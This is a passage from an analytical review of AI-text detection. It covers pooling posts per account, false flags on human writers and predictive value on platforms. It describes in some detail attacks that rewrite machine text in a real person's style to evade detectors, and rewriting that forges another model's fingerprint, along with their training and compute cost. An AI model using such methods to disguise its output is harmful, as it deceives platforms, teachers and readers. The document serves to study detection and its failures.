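A platform would not usually know which model an account uses, so Rivera Soto and colleagues tested detection with examples from a different model. On comments by Mistral-Nemo, the detector reached an AUROC(1) of 0.81 with examples from Mistral-Nemo itself, and 0.75 and 0.76 with examples from two Qwen models. The styles of current chat models are similar enough that examples from a different model still help.

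Pooling five comments was enough to defeat this first attack. Rivera Soto and colleagues averaged a detector's scores over the comments and could then identify the model trained against Fast-DetectGPT. The style detector gave the clearest result, but two older methods, which check how highly a language model ranks each word, also worked. Training against one detector had therefore left some of the traces that similar detectors use.

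### Rewriting in the style of particular people

Rivera Soto and colleagues then built a stronger attack, which copies the style of one real person at a time. They took 16 comments from each of 63,184 Reddit users and had Mistral-7B reword every comment five times. They then trained another copy of Mistral-7B to turn the reworded versions back into the originals, using other comments by the same user as a guide. The trained model takes machine-written text and a few samples of a person's writing, and returns the same content in that person's style.

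A second round of training aimed to make the program's output harder to detect. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise that output, generated 20 versions of each text, and trained the program to prefer the version the classifier rated most human. Earlier attackers had used a ready-made detector for this step, but a classifier trained on this particular program should detect more of its characteristic patterns.

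The attacker supplies 16 texts by the person to be imitated and runs a machine text through the program several times. Each round produces ten candidates and keeps those closest in meaning to the original. In one blender review, the program changed "consistency" to "consistancy" and "their" to "there". On an automatic measure of meaning, the rewritten texts averaged 0.86 similarity to the machine originals, compared with 0.93 for ordinary paraphrases by GPT-4o mini.

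On single texts, the attack worked against every detector, including the one based on style. On pooled texts it eventually failed. It held up to about 50 comments on Reddit, but detectors began to recognise it at about five blog posts. Machine-written blog posts were longer, averaging 104 tokens to the Reddit comments' 58, but this explains only part of the difference, because the attack still lasted for about 2,900 tokens on Reddit and 500 on blogs. Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which consisted of informal Reddit comments. An operator could presumably do better on blogs by training on blogs.

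They repeated the test with newer open models from the Qwen3 and Mistral families. The table gives the AUROC(1) on blogs for the best detector at each pool size. Doubling an AUROC(1) and subtracting 1 gives roughly the average share of machine pools caught at false positive rates between 0 and 1%. The last column shows this share for the attack.

| Blog posts pooled | Unaltered machine text | After the attack | Average share caught after the attack |
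|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 18% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 74% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 95% |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

Choosing the best detector after seeing the results makes the attack look weaker than it would be in practice, since a platform has to choose beforehand. On the other hand, all the detectors pooled texts by averaging their scores. Khan and colleagues found that a learned combination of texts identifies authors much better than an average does, so a detector designed for pools might need fewer posts.

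The attack takes 5.64 seconds per text and needs at most one A100, a processor that data centres use for AI. At that speed, one processor could rewrite about 15,000 texts a day, or 50 posts for each of 300 accounts. Training took a little over a day on eight such processors. Rivera Soto and colleagues list the computing required as a limitation for the attacker, but these requirements would hardly deter an organised operation.

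### Whose texts are in a pool

These results seem to confirm that detectors can identify even very well-disguised machine writing if they have enough text. Whether the results apply to accounts depends on who wrote the human texts in each pool.

The paper's datasets contain one human text per author, with 12,000 comments by 12,000 Reddit users, 12,000 Amazon reviews by 12,000 reviewers, and 7,000 blog posts by 7,000 bloggers. Every human pool of two or more texts must therefore mix authors, although the appendix describes pool size as the number of "documents per author", which suggests that each pool contains one person's writing. The experiment thus leaves out the writer offset, which would remain in an average of one person's texts but largely cancels in an average across 50 people.

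The invented population from the theory section shows how much this can matter. Its standard deviation is 0.5 between people and 1 between posts by the same person, and the human and machine averages are 1 apart. The middle column below assumes that every text in a pool comes from a different source, while the last column assumes that all the texts in a pool come from a single account. Both use a true 1% false positive rate.

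| Texts per pool | Machine pools caught if sources are mixed | Machine accounts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 37% | 20% |
| 10 | 69% | 26% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 34% |

Detection climbs to nearly 100% with mixed sources, as it did in the experiment, but with real accounts from the same population it could never pass 37%, however many posts the detector averaged. An experiment with mixed pools would therefore produce a rising curve whether or not accounts are separable. The curve shows only that the attack's output still differs from human writing as a whole, which is a much weaker finding for anyone deciding about a particular person.

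For each test of the attack, Rivera Soto and colleagues picked a random author to imitate and, for each text, one of three models at random to generate it. They also do not say whether all the texts in a machine pool imitate the same author. If the imitated author changes from text to text, a pool resembles the work of many writers, whereas an operator would normally give each account one persona. In the invented population, though, the mixing of human texts matters most. If the human texts stay mixed and each machine pool comes from one source, the detector still catches 89% of machine pools of 50 texts.

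Results for large pools also rest on very few human examples, apart from any question about who wrote them. If each comment is used once, 12,000 comments make only 240 human pools of 50, and a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to two or three of those pools. The bloggers provide 140 pools of that size.

A better test would compare 50 posts from each of several hundred people with posts from machine accounts that each imitate one person throughout. It would set the threshold on one group of people and measure the false positive rate on another. The Reddit collection behind the attack's training data includes at least 16 comments per user, so researchers could already run a smaller version.

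Rivera Soto and colleagues ran one experiment in which the pooled texts may share an author. They applied the attack to 250 essays and gave the detectors one to five paragraphs. In one version the attacker reworded each whole essay at once, and in the other reworded its paragraphs separately and put them back together. The table gives the AUROC(1) of the best detector.

| Paragraphs | Unaltered | Whole essay reworded at once | Paragraphs reworded separately |
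|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

Splitting helps the attacker because the program learned from short comments and handles long passages badly. Five paragraphs reworded separately gave an average detection rate of about 48%, compared with 74% for five blog posts. Detection may have risen more slowly for the paragraphs because those in a pool had the same author. But the genre and the texts also differed, and the middle column reaches 1.00 under the same conditions, so this comparison cannot establish the cause. The last column is still the relevant one for a teacher, because a student can split an essay as easily as Rivera Soto and colleagues did.

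### From detection rates to distance

The first version of their paper also used the pooled results to estimate how far apart human and machine writing are. It solves the sample-size formula of Chakraborty and colleagues for the overlap between the two distributions, which is 1 minus the total variation distance δ:

overlap = 1 − √( log(2/(1 − ε)) / n ),

where ε is the AUROC that a detector reaches with n texts. Rivera Soto and colleagues calculate this for pools of 1 to 200 texts and take the area under the resulting curve, which they call AURA. For the style detector, the attack that imitates people scored 0.78. All the other attacks scored 0.00, as did unaltered machine text.

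They interpret the formula as the largest overlap that the results allow. But the theorem gives a number of texts that is sufficient for detection, not one that is necessary, so the formula gives the smallest overlap instead. Suppose the best possible detector reaches an AUROC of 0.9 with 50 texts. The distance can then be no more than √(log 20 / 50), or 0.24, because a larger distance would have made detection easier. The overlap is therefore at least 0.76. This holds only if no better detector exists, which nobody can establish by testing seven detectors. AURA is a reasonable way to rank attacks against a given set of detectors, but it does not bound how much human and machine writing overlap. The mixed pools also affect it.

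### A style detector trained on the same task

The attack learns to undo a paraphrase and recover a person's style. The style encoder in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, from June 2026, learns from almost the same task, also using 16 posts from each of 63,184 Reddit users. Its training requires only human texts and machine paraphrases of them, whereas earlier style embeddings required labels showing which posts had the same author.

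During training, a language model learns to reconstruct the original text from its paraphrase. It also receives two lists of numbers about the original, one for its meaning and one from the style encoder. The component that supplies the meaning stays fixed, so the style encoder can help only by recording what the paraphrase changed, such as punctuation, sentence structure and word choice. Training the meaning component too lowered the later detection score from 0.96 to 0.91.

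That 0.96 is an AUROC(1) on ordinary machine text, with five machine-written examples as references. The best earlier style embedding reached 0.89. The five examples are not a pool from the account under examination, so the result does not directly show how many posts a platform would need. Still, a stronger detector of single texts should need fewer posts to reach a given accuracy when applied to pools.

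The encoder also coped with ordinary paraphrasing when its reference examples included texts paraphrased in the same way. The experimenters reworded a growing share of the test texts with the paraphraser of Krishna and colleagues. With paraphrased reference examples, the AUROC(1) stayed above 0.90 even when most of the test texts were reworded. It fell considerably further without them. An attacker with a private rewriting program would deprive the detector of suitable references, much as a private obfuscator does in authorship studies.

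Another version needs no examples from the model in question. Because machine texts cluster together in style while human texts scatter, the detector learns the centre of the machine cluster and treats texts far from it as human. On a large benchmark it reached an AUROC(1) of 0.78, compared with 0.81 for a classifier trained on the same data and 0.54 for Binoculars. Its full AUROC was higher than the classifier's on models missing from the training data (0.97 against 0.93) but lower on unfamiliar kinds of text (0.91 against 0.95).

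An attack that imitates many different people targets this clustering by scattering machine texts among human styles. The encoder's tests did not include that attack. Because the encoder learned from machine paraphrases of human posts, it may be sensitive to features the attack fails to restore. But the encoder and the attack may equally miss the same features, and the encoder would then not detect their absence.

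### Traces that point to the wrong model

A trace that persists through every text in a pool may have been planted. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, studied classifiers that identify which model wrote a text. They had Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT summarise the same news stories, scientific papers, conversations and how-to articles. On unaltered summaries, their classifiers identified the right model 85.9% of the time. They then tried to make a summary by one model look like the work of another model, chosen in advance.

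Their method first compares two models' summaries of the same documents and turns the differences into rewriting instructions. To make GPT resemble Gemini, for example, one instruction adds words such as "this" and "also", and another splits long sentences. A language model applies the instructions in several ways, and the attackers' own classifier picks the version closest to the target. The attackers use the selected rewrites to train a small four-billion-parameter model, which then does the rewriting in one pass. A final training stage rewards this model first for keeping the facts and only then for resembling the target.

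Yuan and colleagues tested the rewrites on classifiers that the attackers had never queried and that were trained on different documents. The classifiers attributed 70.2% of the news summaries, and 60.8% of the summaries across all four kinds of text, to the chosen model. The best of six existing rewriting methods reached 33.1%. The attack also made summaries by an open model pass for commercial models' work 68.3% of the time.

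Forging a chosen model's style is harder than hiding the true source, where any wrong answer will do. It also does more harm to pooling, because it makes the classifier's wrong answers agree. If an evasion attack instead makes the classifier guess at random among the other models, its answers will scatter over many texts and reveal the problem. At the 70% success rate for news, and if successes are independent, there is about a 95% chance that more than half of 20 forged summaries would be attributed to the chosen model. Yuan and colleagues judged summaries one at a time, so the 95% figure is a calculation, not one of their results.

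Forging a model's fingerprint could make it harder to link accounts run by the same operator. The operator could give every account the fingerprint of a popular model, to hide them among its honest users, or give each account a different fingerprint, to hide their shared source. The forgery does not make machine text look human, so it does not necessarily protect an account from a detector that only checks whether its text is machine-written.

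## Studies of human writers wrongly flagged as machines

Experiments with mixed pools cannot show how a detector performs on many texts by one person. Studies of wrongly flagged people test detectors on ordinary human writing to find whose prose they mistake for a machine's. These studies show that detectors wrongly flag some writers more often than others, though which writers depends on the detector.

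### Second-language writers and predictable prose

The best-known evidence comes from the first months after ChatGPT's release. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones.

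Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words and simpler sentences, which lowers the perplexity of their text and makes it look machine-written. The essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest.

"GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers" tested whether low perplexity explained the false positives by having ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary. When ChatGPT made the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, their perplexity rose and the average false positive rate fell to 12%. When it simplified the American essays, their perplexity fell and the detectors flagged 57% of them. The second result is harder to interpret because ChatGPT had rewritten those essays, so flagging them was no longer plainly wrong. But the detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays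 after ChatGPT had revised them, which suggests that the detectors were responding to vocabulary rather than authorship.

The same weakness helped machine text evade detection. The detectors initially caught all 31 college application essays that ChatGPT wrote. After ChatGPT revised them in "literary language", the detection rate fell to 13%, far below the rate at which the detectors flagged human learners.

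The detectors also tended to make the same mistakes. All seven flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, with an average rate of 61%, they would have agreed on about three essays at most. Running a text through several detectors therefore gives much less protection than it would if their errors were independent. Trying detectors until one flags the text is worse still, since 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one detector.

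The study is small, and its two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as in language. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was four years old at the time. The study's results are good evidence of how low perplexity can produce false positives, but we cannot use them to estimate the error rate of a detector sold today.

### Detectors built for a particular group of writers

Jiang and colleagues at ETS, which runs the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, got a different result. The detectors they built for GRE essays generated by ChatGPT were close to 100% accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers.

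The two findings are compatible. A testing organisation has many past essays by people similar to those it will judge, answering similar questions. A detector trained on these essays can learn that plain English is common among human test takers. A general detector with a fixed perplexity cut-off lacks this information. A writer's offset therefore depends on both the writer and the detector, and the same person may score far above the human average on one detector and near it on another.

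Averages across studies hide this difference. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review about medical students, reports that detectors in six experiments flagged a median of 55.7% of non-native writing and 3.2% of native writing. The review concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation on a single submission. Jiang's result shows that this ratio does not apply to every detector, though it may describe the ones tested. The detector company Turnitin also reported that its own product showed a significant difference between native and non-native writers only on texts under 300 words, below its recommended minimum.

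### The same manuscripts before and after editing

When detectors flag one group of writers more often than another, the comparison alone can't show whether the cause is language or something else, such as subject matter. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the same text before and after editing. Non-native speakers wrote the 135,389 documents, mostly academic manuscripts and application essays, and native-speaking editors corrected them for the company Wordvice. Jeong works for Wordvice, which supplied the data and has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited text.

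Park and colleagues ran 13 detectors on both versions. The table shows results for seven of them on the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treat as human-written.

| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI's GPT-2 detector) | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
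| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Much of the range from 0% to 100% comes from the cut-offs. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For a detector based on log-likelihood, this cut-off is equivalent to −5 per token. That detector flagged 99.8% of the originals, as would be expected from Janga and Zhan's data, in which human texts of 200 tokens averaged −3.46, well on the machine side of the cut-off. For Fast-DetectGPT the cut-off is 0, close to the typical human score and far below the typical machine score of 3. The rate for Binoculars is also doubtful, because the conversion formula, as printed, gives a higher machine score to a higher ratio, whereas in Binoculars a low ratio indicates machine text.

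The changes between versions are better evidence, since each detector applied the same cut-off to both. Editing made Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flag more manuscripts and MAGE flag fewer. Another table in the paper gives somewhat different rates for the same years, such as 21.9% and 8.9% for MAGE, but it shows the same direction of change for each of these three detectors. Heavier editing produced larger shifts. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the least edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 in the most edited fifth. For six of the 13 detectors, however, the average shift was too small to matter by the usual statistical standards.

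The study has no comparison group of native speakers, so it cannot measure bias against non-native ones. But it shows that a person's offset can change even when no machine is involved. Someone who starts paying an editor will, on average, look slightly more machine-like to Fast-DetectGPT and less machine-like to MAGE. A platform that compares an account with its own past could mistake this change for a switch to a language model.

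### Other differences between writers

*Who Writes What* examined several attributes of writers at once, using two essays by each of 2,569 people, mostly learners of English in Asia. Besides language level, the writer's field of study affected the accuracy of five of the ten detectors, while the writer's sex affected none. These accuracy figures mostly reflect how many machine essays a detector caught, not how many human essays it wrongly flagged, because there were 12 essays by language models for every human one. The models were told to write like a person with the same background as the human writer. Binoculars, for example, was about 90% accurate for native speakers and 94–95% for learners. It may have wrongly flagged more native speakers, or only missed more of the machine essays imitating them.

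Many autistic people report that others take their writing for a machine's. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran a detector on some 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums on similar subjects. The detector was OpenAI's RoBERTa model from 2019, the same one that flagged over 90% of Wordvice's manuscripts. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. After adjusting for differences such as post length, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for posts from the autism forums. When they cut all posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%, and the odds were 50% higher.

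The absolute difference is about five posts in a thousand. This may understate the real gap, because some people in the general forums are autistic and some in the autism forums are not. But the posts also differed in topic, and some from after 2020 may contain machine text. Perplexity does not explain the difference, since it was about the same or slightly higher in posts from the autism forums. Results from a single old detector are weak evidence about current ones, but they suggest that writers can be at higher risk of being wrongly flagged for reasons other than a limited vocabulary.

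Politics may be another reason human writers are wrongly flagged. *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) used the timing of online texts to audit a wide range of detectors outside the laboratory. The detectors produced considerable false positives and flagged liberal political discourse more often than conservative discourse. For someone who argues about politics every day, such a skew would become part of the writer's offset.

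### Human text that a machine has polished

All these studies assume that a text is written either by a human or by a machine. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, which relies on GPTZero, describes this distinction as "excessively dualistic". Many people write a draft themselves and then ask a language model to correct it. Whether a flag on the result is an error depends on the rule in force. Some scientific conferences forbid reviewers to use language models, while others let reviewers use them to polish a review they wrote themselves. A flag on a polished review is therefore a false accusation only where polishing is allowed.

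*Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested 12 detectors on polished text and found that they often flagged it even when the changes were minimal. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Saha, Juneja and colleagues had several models improve the grammar, flow and clarity of human peer reviews from 2013 to 2017 without changing the content. They discarded any result more than 25% longer than the original. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human", and the table counts only "AI" labels.

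| Review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human, unpolished | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Polished by GPT-5 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 2.9% |
| Polished by Qwen3 30B | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Polished by an older model, then reworded by Undetectable AI | 3.6% | 65.6% |

When a reviewer always polishes with the same program, the choice of program becomes part of that writer's offset. On every review, a regular Qwen3 user would be about seven times as likely as a regular GPT-5 user to be wrongly flagged by GPTZero. The last row concerns a reviewer who polishes a review and then runs it through a rewording service to avoid a false accusation. Before rewording, each detector labelled 3.0% of such reviews as "AI". Rewording barely changed Pangram's rate but increased GPTZero's more than twentyfold.

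The request to the model also matters. When Saha and colleagues attached the paper under review, left out the instruction to keep the content, or set a generous word limit, the models sometimes added their own criticisms. Pangram labelled around 20% of the reviews these looser requests produced as "AI". A reviewer who meant only to polish their writing may therefore have submitted points that came from a machine, and it is debatable whether the detector or the reviewer made the mistake.

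Other detectors react far more strongly to polishing. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, applied a detector called MELD to conference and journal reviews, setting the threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of 110,080 reviews from before 2023. No single conference or journal had a rate above 0.4%. MELD flagged all of 5,000 fully generated reviews, but it also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that the model GPT-6 Luna had polished. The near-zero rate on older reviews therefore understates the risk to present-day reviewers, who have access to such models. Gusev concludes that the labels "must not support action against an individual reviewer".

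Pooling would make this problem worse for a conference that permits polishing. Suppose a reviewer polishes every review, and MELD flags each one independently with a probability of 39.5%. A rule that accuses anyone with at least three flagged reviews out of ten would accuse this reviewer with a probability of 82%, but would almost never accuse someone who does not use a model. The rule would work well for a conference that bans language models altogether. If polishing is allowed, however, it would accuse reviewers like this one, who followed the rules, about twice as often as a verdict on a single review would.

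### Whether detectors flag the same people again

None of these studies measures how often a detector that has wrongly flagged one of a person's texts will also wrongly flag the next. Chambers and Kelley deliberately kept only one post per user. *Who Writes What* has two essays per person but averages its results over groups of writers. Saha and colleagues used reviews of about 350 words, which Pangram usually judges as a single passage.

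Saha and colleagues explain why it matters whether a detector repeats its errors across a paper's passages. In 2026 a section of the machine learning conference NeurIPS rejected 178 papers without review because Pangram had flagged a large share of their passages. Suppose an author has polished a paper of 20 passages, and Pangram wrongly flags 3% of polished passages. If the errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least half of the paper is less than one in a billion. If the author's style makes Pangram give every passage the same verdict, the chance is 3%. Saha and colleagues note that their data provide no evidence for or against such a link between passages.

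There are some hints that errors repeat. Chambers and Kelley mention two researchers, Gegg-Harrison and Quarterman, who ran a small collection of their own writing through several popular detectors and found much higher false positive rates than the makers had published. But they are not a representative sample, since there were only two of them and both already suspected that detectors misjudge them.

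Park and colleagues studied editors rather than authors. They looked at 280 editors who had each worked on at least 50 documents, and found that the change in detector score after editing differed between editors by more than chance would explain. They consider the effect negligible because a regression explained only 0.5% of the variation, but the predictors they list describe the kind and amount of editing, not who did it. Their other test statistic implies that the editor accounts for between 0.7% and 6% of the variation, depending on the total number of documents, which they do not give. Even such small shares matter once texts are pooled, because averaging over an editor's documents reduces the random variation but not the constant difference between editors. The two are equal at about 15 documents if the editor's share is 6%, and at about 150 if it is 0.7%.

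The invented population from the theory section, in which human accounts average 0 and machine accounts 1, illustrates how repeated testing would affect individual writers. Suppose a platform flags every account whose average score exceeds 1.2, and two honest writers have long-run averages of 1.0 and 1.4. The last column gives the share of wrongly flagged people whom the platform would flag again if it repeated the test on the same number of new posts.

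| Posts pooled | All human accounts flagged | Chance of flagging the writer at 1.0 | Chance of flagging the writer at 1.4 | Wrongly flagged people flagged again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 42% | 58% | 22% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 26% | 74% | 33% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 8% | 92% | 60% |
| 200 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 79% |

With one post, the two writers run similar risks, and most false flags are bad luck. With 200 posts, the platform almost never flags the first writer and almost always flags the second. Pooling posts greatly lowers the overall false positive rate, but the remaining errors fall on the same few people each time, because averaging doesn't remove their offsets. A wrongly flagged person who asks for a second test on new writing will usually fail it, and the platform may take this as confirmation. At 50 posts, 60% of wrongly flagged people would fail the second test, compared with 1% if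 errors were independent.

Pooling can also widen the relative gap between groups. Suppose one group, such as second-language writers, has offsets that are 0.5 higher on average. With one post per account, the platform flags 27% of the group and 14% of everyone else. With 50 posts, it flags 8.9% and 1.0%. Both rates have fallen, but members of the group have gone from about twice as likely to be wrongly flagged to more than eight times as likely. A modest difference on single posts, like the one between the Reddit forums, could therefore become a larger relative difference between accounts if it comes from constant offsets.

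Existing data could help to show how large the offsets are in practice. Two texts per person are enough for an estimate, because the covariance between a writer's first and second scores equals the variance of the offsets if the random parts of the two scores are independent. The essays in *Who Writes What* would allow this test for its 2,569 writers. At a 5% false positive rate, a detector would flag about six people on both essays if its errors were independent, and 128 if it flagged the same people every time.

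## Detectors in use: base rates and what a flagged account means

Anyone who acts on a flag needs to know how likely it is that a machine wrote the flagged text. This probability, called the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of examined texts or accounts that are machine-written.

### From error rates to predictive value

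If π is the base rate, then

PPV = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of all essays are machine-written, 95% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are, out of 10,000 essays it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495, so 16% of its flags are correct. Schnell also warns that a result such as "98% AI-generated" may be a rescaled model score or an estimate of the share of sentences that look machine-written, rather than a probability. Even a well-calibrated probability holds only for the base rate in the collection used to calibrate it.

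For accounts, the PPV also depends on the pooling rule. Suppose a hypothetical platform has a million accounts, 20,000 (2%) of them machine-run, and each account has fifty posts. The detector flags 80% of machine posts and 0.5% of human ones. If the platform checks one random post per account, 77% of the accounts it flags are machine-run.

Suppose the platform instead checks all fifty of an account's posts and flags the account on any single hit. If errors are independent, it flags 1 − 0.995^50, or 22%, of human accounts. That is about 217,000 people. It also flags practically all of the 20,000 machine accounts, but these make up only 8% of the flagged accounts. Requiring ten hits solves this problem, because human accounts average 0.25 hits in fifty posts and it is very unlikely that even one of the 980,000 would reach ten by chance. Machine accounts average forty hits, so nearly all of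 them would still be flagged.

But errors may not be independent. Suppose that one person in 200 writes in a way that makes the detector flag 30% of their posts. The platform would have 4,900 such people, and about 4,700 of them would reach ten flagged posts.

| Rule and type of error | People wrongly flagged | PPV if 2% of accounts are machines | PPV if 0.2% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hit, independent errors | 217,000 | 8% | 0.9% |
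| Ten hits, independent errors | 0 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Ten hits, one person in 200 flagged on 30% of posts | 4,700 | 81% | 29% |

Testing the detector on single posts would not reveal which of the last two rows applies. The 4,900 people add only 0.15 percentage points to the average false positive rate. If everyone else's rate is 0.35%, the average is still 0.5%, and a company could truthfully advertise that figure in both cases.

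If the platform raised the threshold to 25 hits, it would clear all but about 12 of the 4,900 people and still catch practically every machine account, as long as the detector kept flagging 80% of machine posts. If operators reword their posts until the detector flags just 30%, their accounts collect hits at the same rate as those people, and no threshold can separate the two groups. The platform would then catch 96% of machine accounts with a threshold of ten hits and 0.2% with a threshold of 25, and in either case 80% of the accounts it flagged would be machine accounts.

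### Admissions essays from before and after ChatGPT

Testing whether errors fall on the same people requires several texts by each of many people who certainly did not use a language model. The best field data come from university admissions. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran commercial detectors on 7,462 applications submitted to an American master's program in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Each application included five essays of 250 to 500 words. OpenAI released ChatGPT one day before the 2022 deadline, so Isley and colleagues treat all essays from 2020 to 2022 as human-written and any flags on them as false positives. From 2023, applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI.

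GPTZero gives a confidence level with each label. In their main analysis, Isley and colleagues count an essay as AI-generated only if GPTZero labels it "AI" with high confidence, and they count an applicant as an AI user if at least one essay meets this standard. This is the any-hit rule, but it works far better here than on the invented platform because each person has only five texts and the error rate per text is very low. Over the three years before ChatGPT, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants on average. The same rule with Pangram's "AI" label wrongly flagged 0.3%.

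If a detector wrongly flags each essay independently with probability p, a fraction 1 − (1 − p)^5 of applicants will have at least one of their five essays flagged. That fraction is lower if the detector keeps flagging the same people, and it falls to p if every flagged person has all five essays flagged. The table compares the prediction under independence with the actual rates.

| Label and year | Essays flagged | Applicants expected if flags are independent | Applicants flagged |
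|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence, 2020 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence, 2021 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence, 2022 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Pangram "AI" or "Mixed", 2020 | 1.4% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| Pangram "AI" or "Mixed", 2021 | 1.6% | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| Pangram "AI" or "Mixed", 2022 | 2.8% | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence, 2025 | 29.4% | 82.5% | 56.1% |

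With the strict GPTZero label, the rates before ChatGPT match the prediction for independent errors as closely as the rounding allows. But the evidence is limited, because these false positives came from only about 30 applicants, judging by the reported standard errors.

Pangram's broader label produced more flags, and the share of applicants flagged was slightly below the rate predicted from independent errors every year, because clearly more of the errors were repeats on the same applicant. In 2022, Pangram flagged 14 essays per 100 applicants. These came from 11.9 applicants, so about 2.1 of the flags were repeats, compared with about 0.8 if errors were independent. A few applicants may have used ChatGPT on the day it was released in 2022, but 2020 and 2021 also had more repeats than chance would predict.

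Five essays per person are too few to rule out a small group of people whom a detector flags often. If one applicant in 200 had a 30% chance of a flag on each essay, as on the invented platform, the predicted applicant rate for 2020 under Pangram's broader label would fall only from 6.8% to 6.5%. The actual rate was 6.3%.

The results for the strict GPTZero label are consistent only with a smaller such group. A group as large as the one above would account for all the wrongly flagged essays, and the detector would have flagged about 0.4% of applicants, half the actual rate. A group of one in 1,000 would still fit the data. On the invented platform, about 940 people would then be wrongly flagged under the ten-hit rule. The PPV would be about 96% if 2% of accounts were machines and 68% if 0.2% were.

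In 2025 the same strict label flagged at least one essay by 56.1% of applicants. The flags were now heavily concentrated, averaging 2.6 essays per flagged applicant, as one would expect if some people use a language model for much of their application and others not at all. The number of flagged essays is therefore informative. If errors are independent, requiring two flagged essays instead of one would remove nearly all false accusations. Isley and colleagues do not report how many applicants had two or more flagged essays before ChatGPT, a figure that would test this directly.

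If the false positive rate was still 0.8% in 2025, then at least 98% of the flagged applicants submitted an essay written mainly by AI. This figure is high largely because the base rate was high. In a program where only 1% of applicants used AI, the same rule would be right about at most 56% of the applicants it flagged, even if it caught every user. The 0.8% rate may no longer apply. Honest applicants in 2025 could have used software that rewrites sentences while correcting grammar, and nobody can measure the false positive rate on their essays without knowing who wrote what.

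Isley and colleagues could not estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, and they think 56% probably underestimates AI use. Pangram's "AI" label flagged 45.9% of applicants in the same year. Since both detectors rarely flagged older essays, either Pangram missed many AI users whom GPTZero caught, or GPTZero produced more false positives on recent essays.

The program prohibited AI but did not screen essays with detectors, so applicants had little reason to reword their essays to evade detection. The results therefore show how well pooling works on people who mostly are not trying to evade it. If the program announced screening, some applicants would presumably pay for a rewording service, and detection could drop sharply, as it did on single texts.

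How a university prepares the files also affects the error rate. Isley and colleagues first removed headers, essay questions and formatting marks from the text. This changed the label of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. An office that pasted whole files into a detector could therefore get many more flags than the table suggests.

Admissions staff already act on their own impressions, which are much less accurate than a detector's results. Five of them rated essays for signs of AI and achieved an AUROC of 0.70. They also gave lower quality ratings to essays they believed to be machine-written, and the gap remained after Isley and colleagues adjusted for the measured quality of the writing. In the 2023 and 2024 admissions rounds, each AI-flagged essay was associated with a 1.5-point lower chance of admission among otherwise similar applicants. A formal detector would replace these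 impressions and make fewer errors, though its errors would be more visible.

Isley and colleagues also cite *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a 2025 audit of commercial detectors by the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, as independent evidence that false positives and false negatives are rare. According to the Late to the Future blog post *Substack's AI detector isn't broken*, Pangram was nearly perfect in the audit on samples of 500 to 1,000 words. Most social media posts are much shorter. Even if the average error rate per text is low, the errors may fall repeatedly on the same people.

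### How much social media text is machine-written

Calculating a detector's PPV on a real platform requires knowing what share of the platform's accounts are machine-run. Most published estimates count texts rather than accounts, and they depend heavily on which texts the researchers include.

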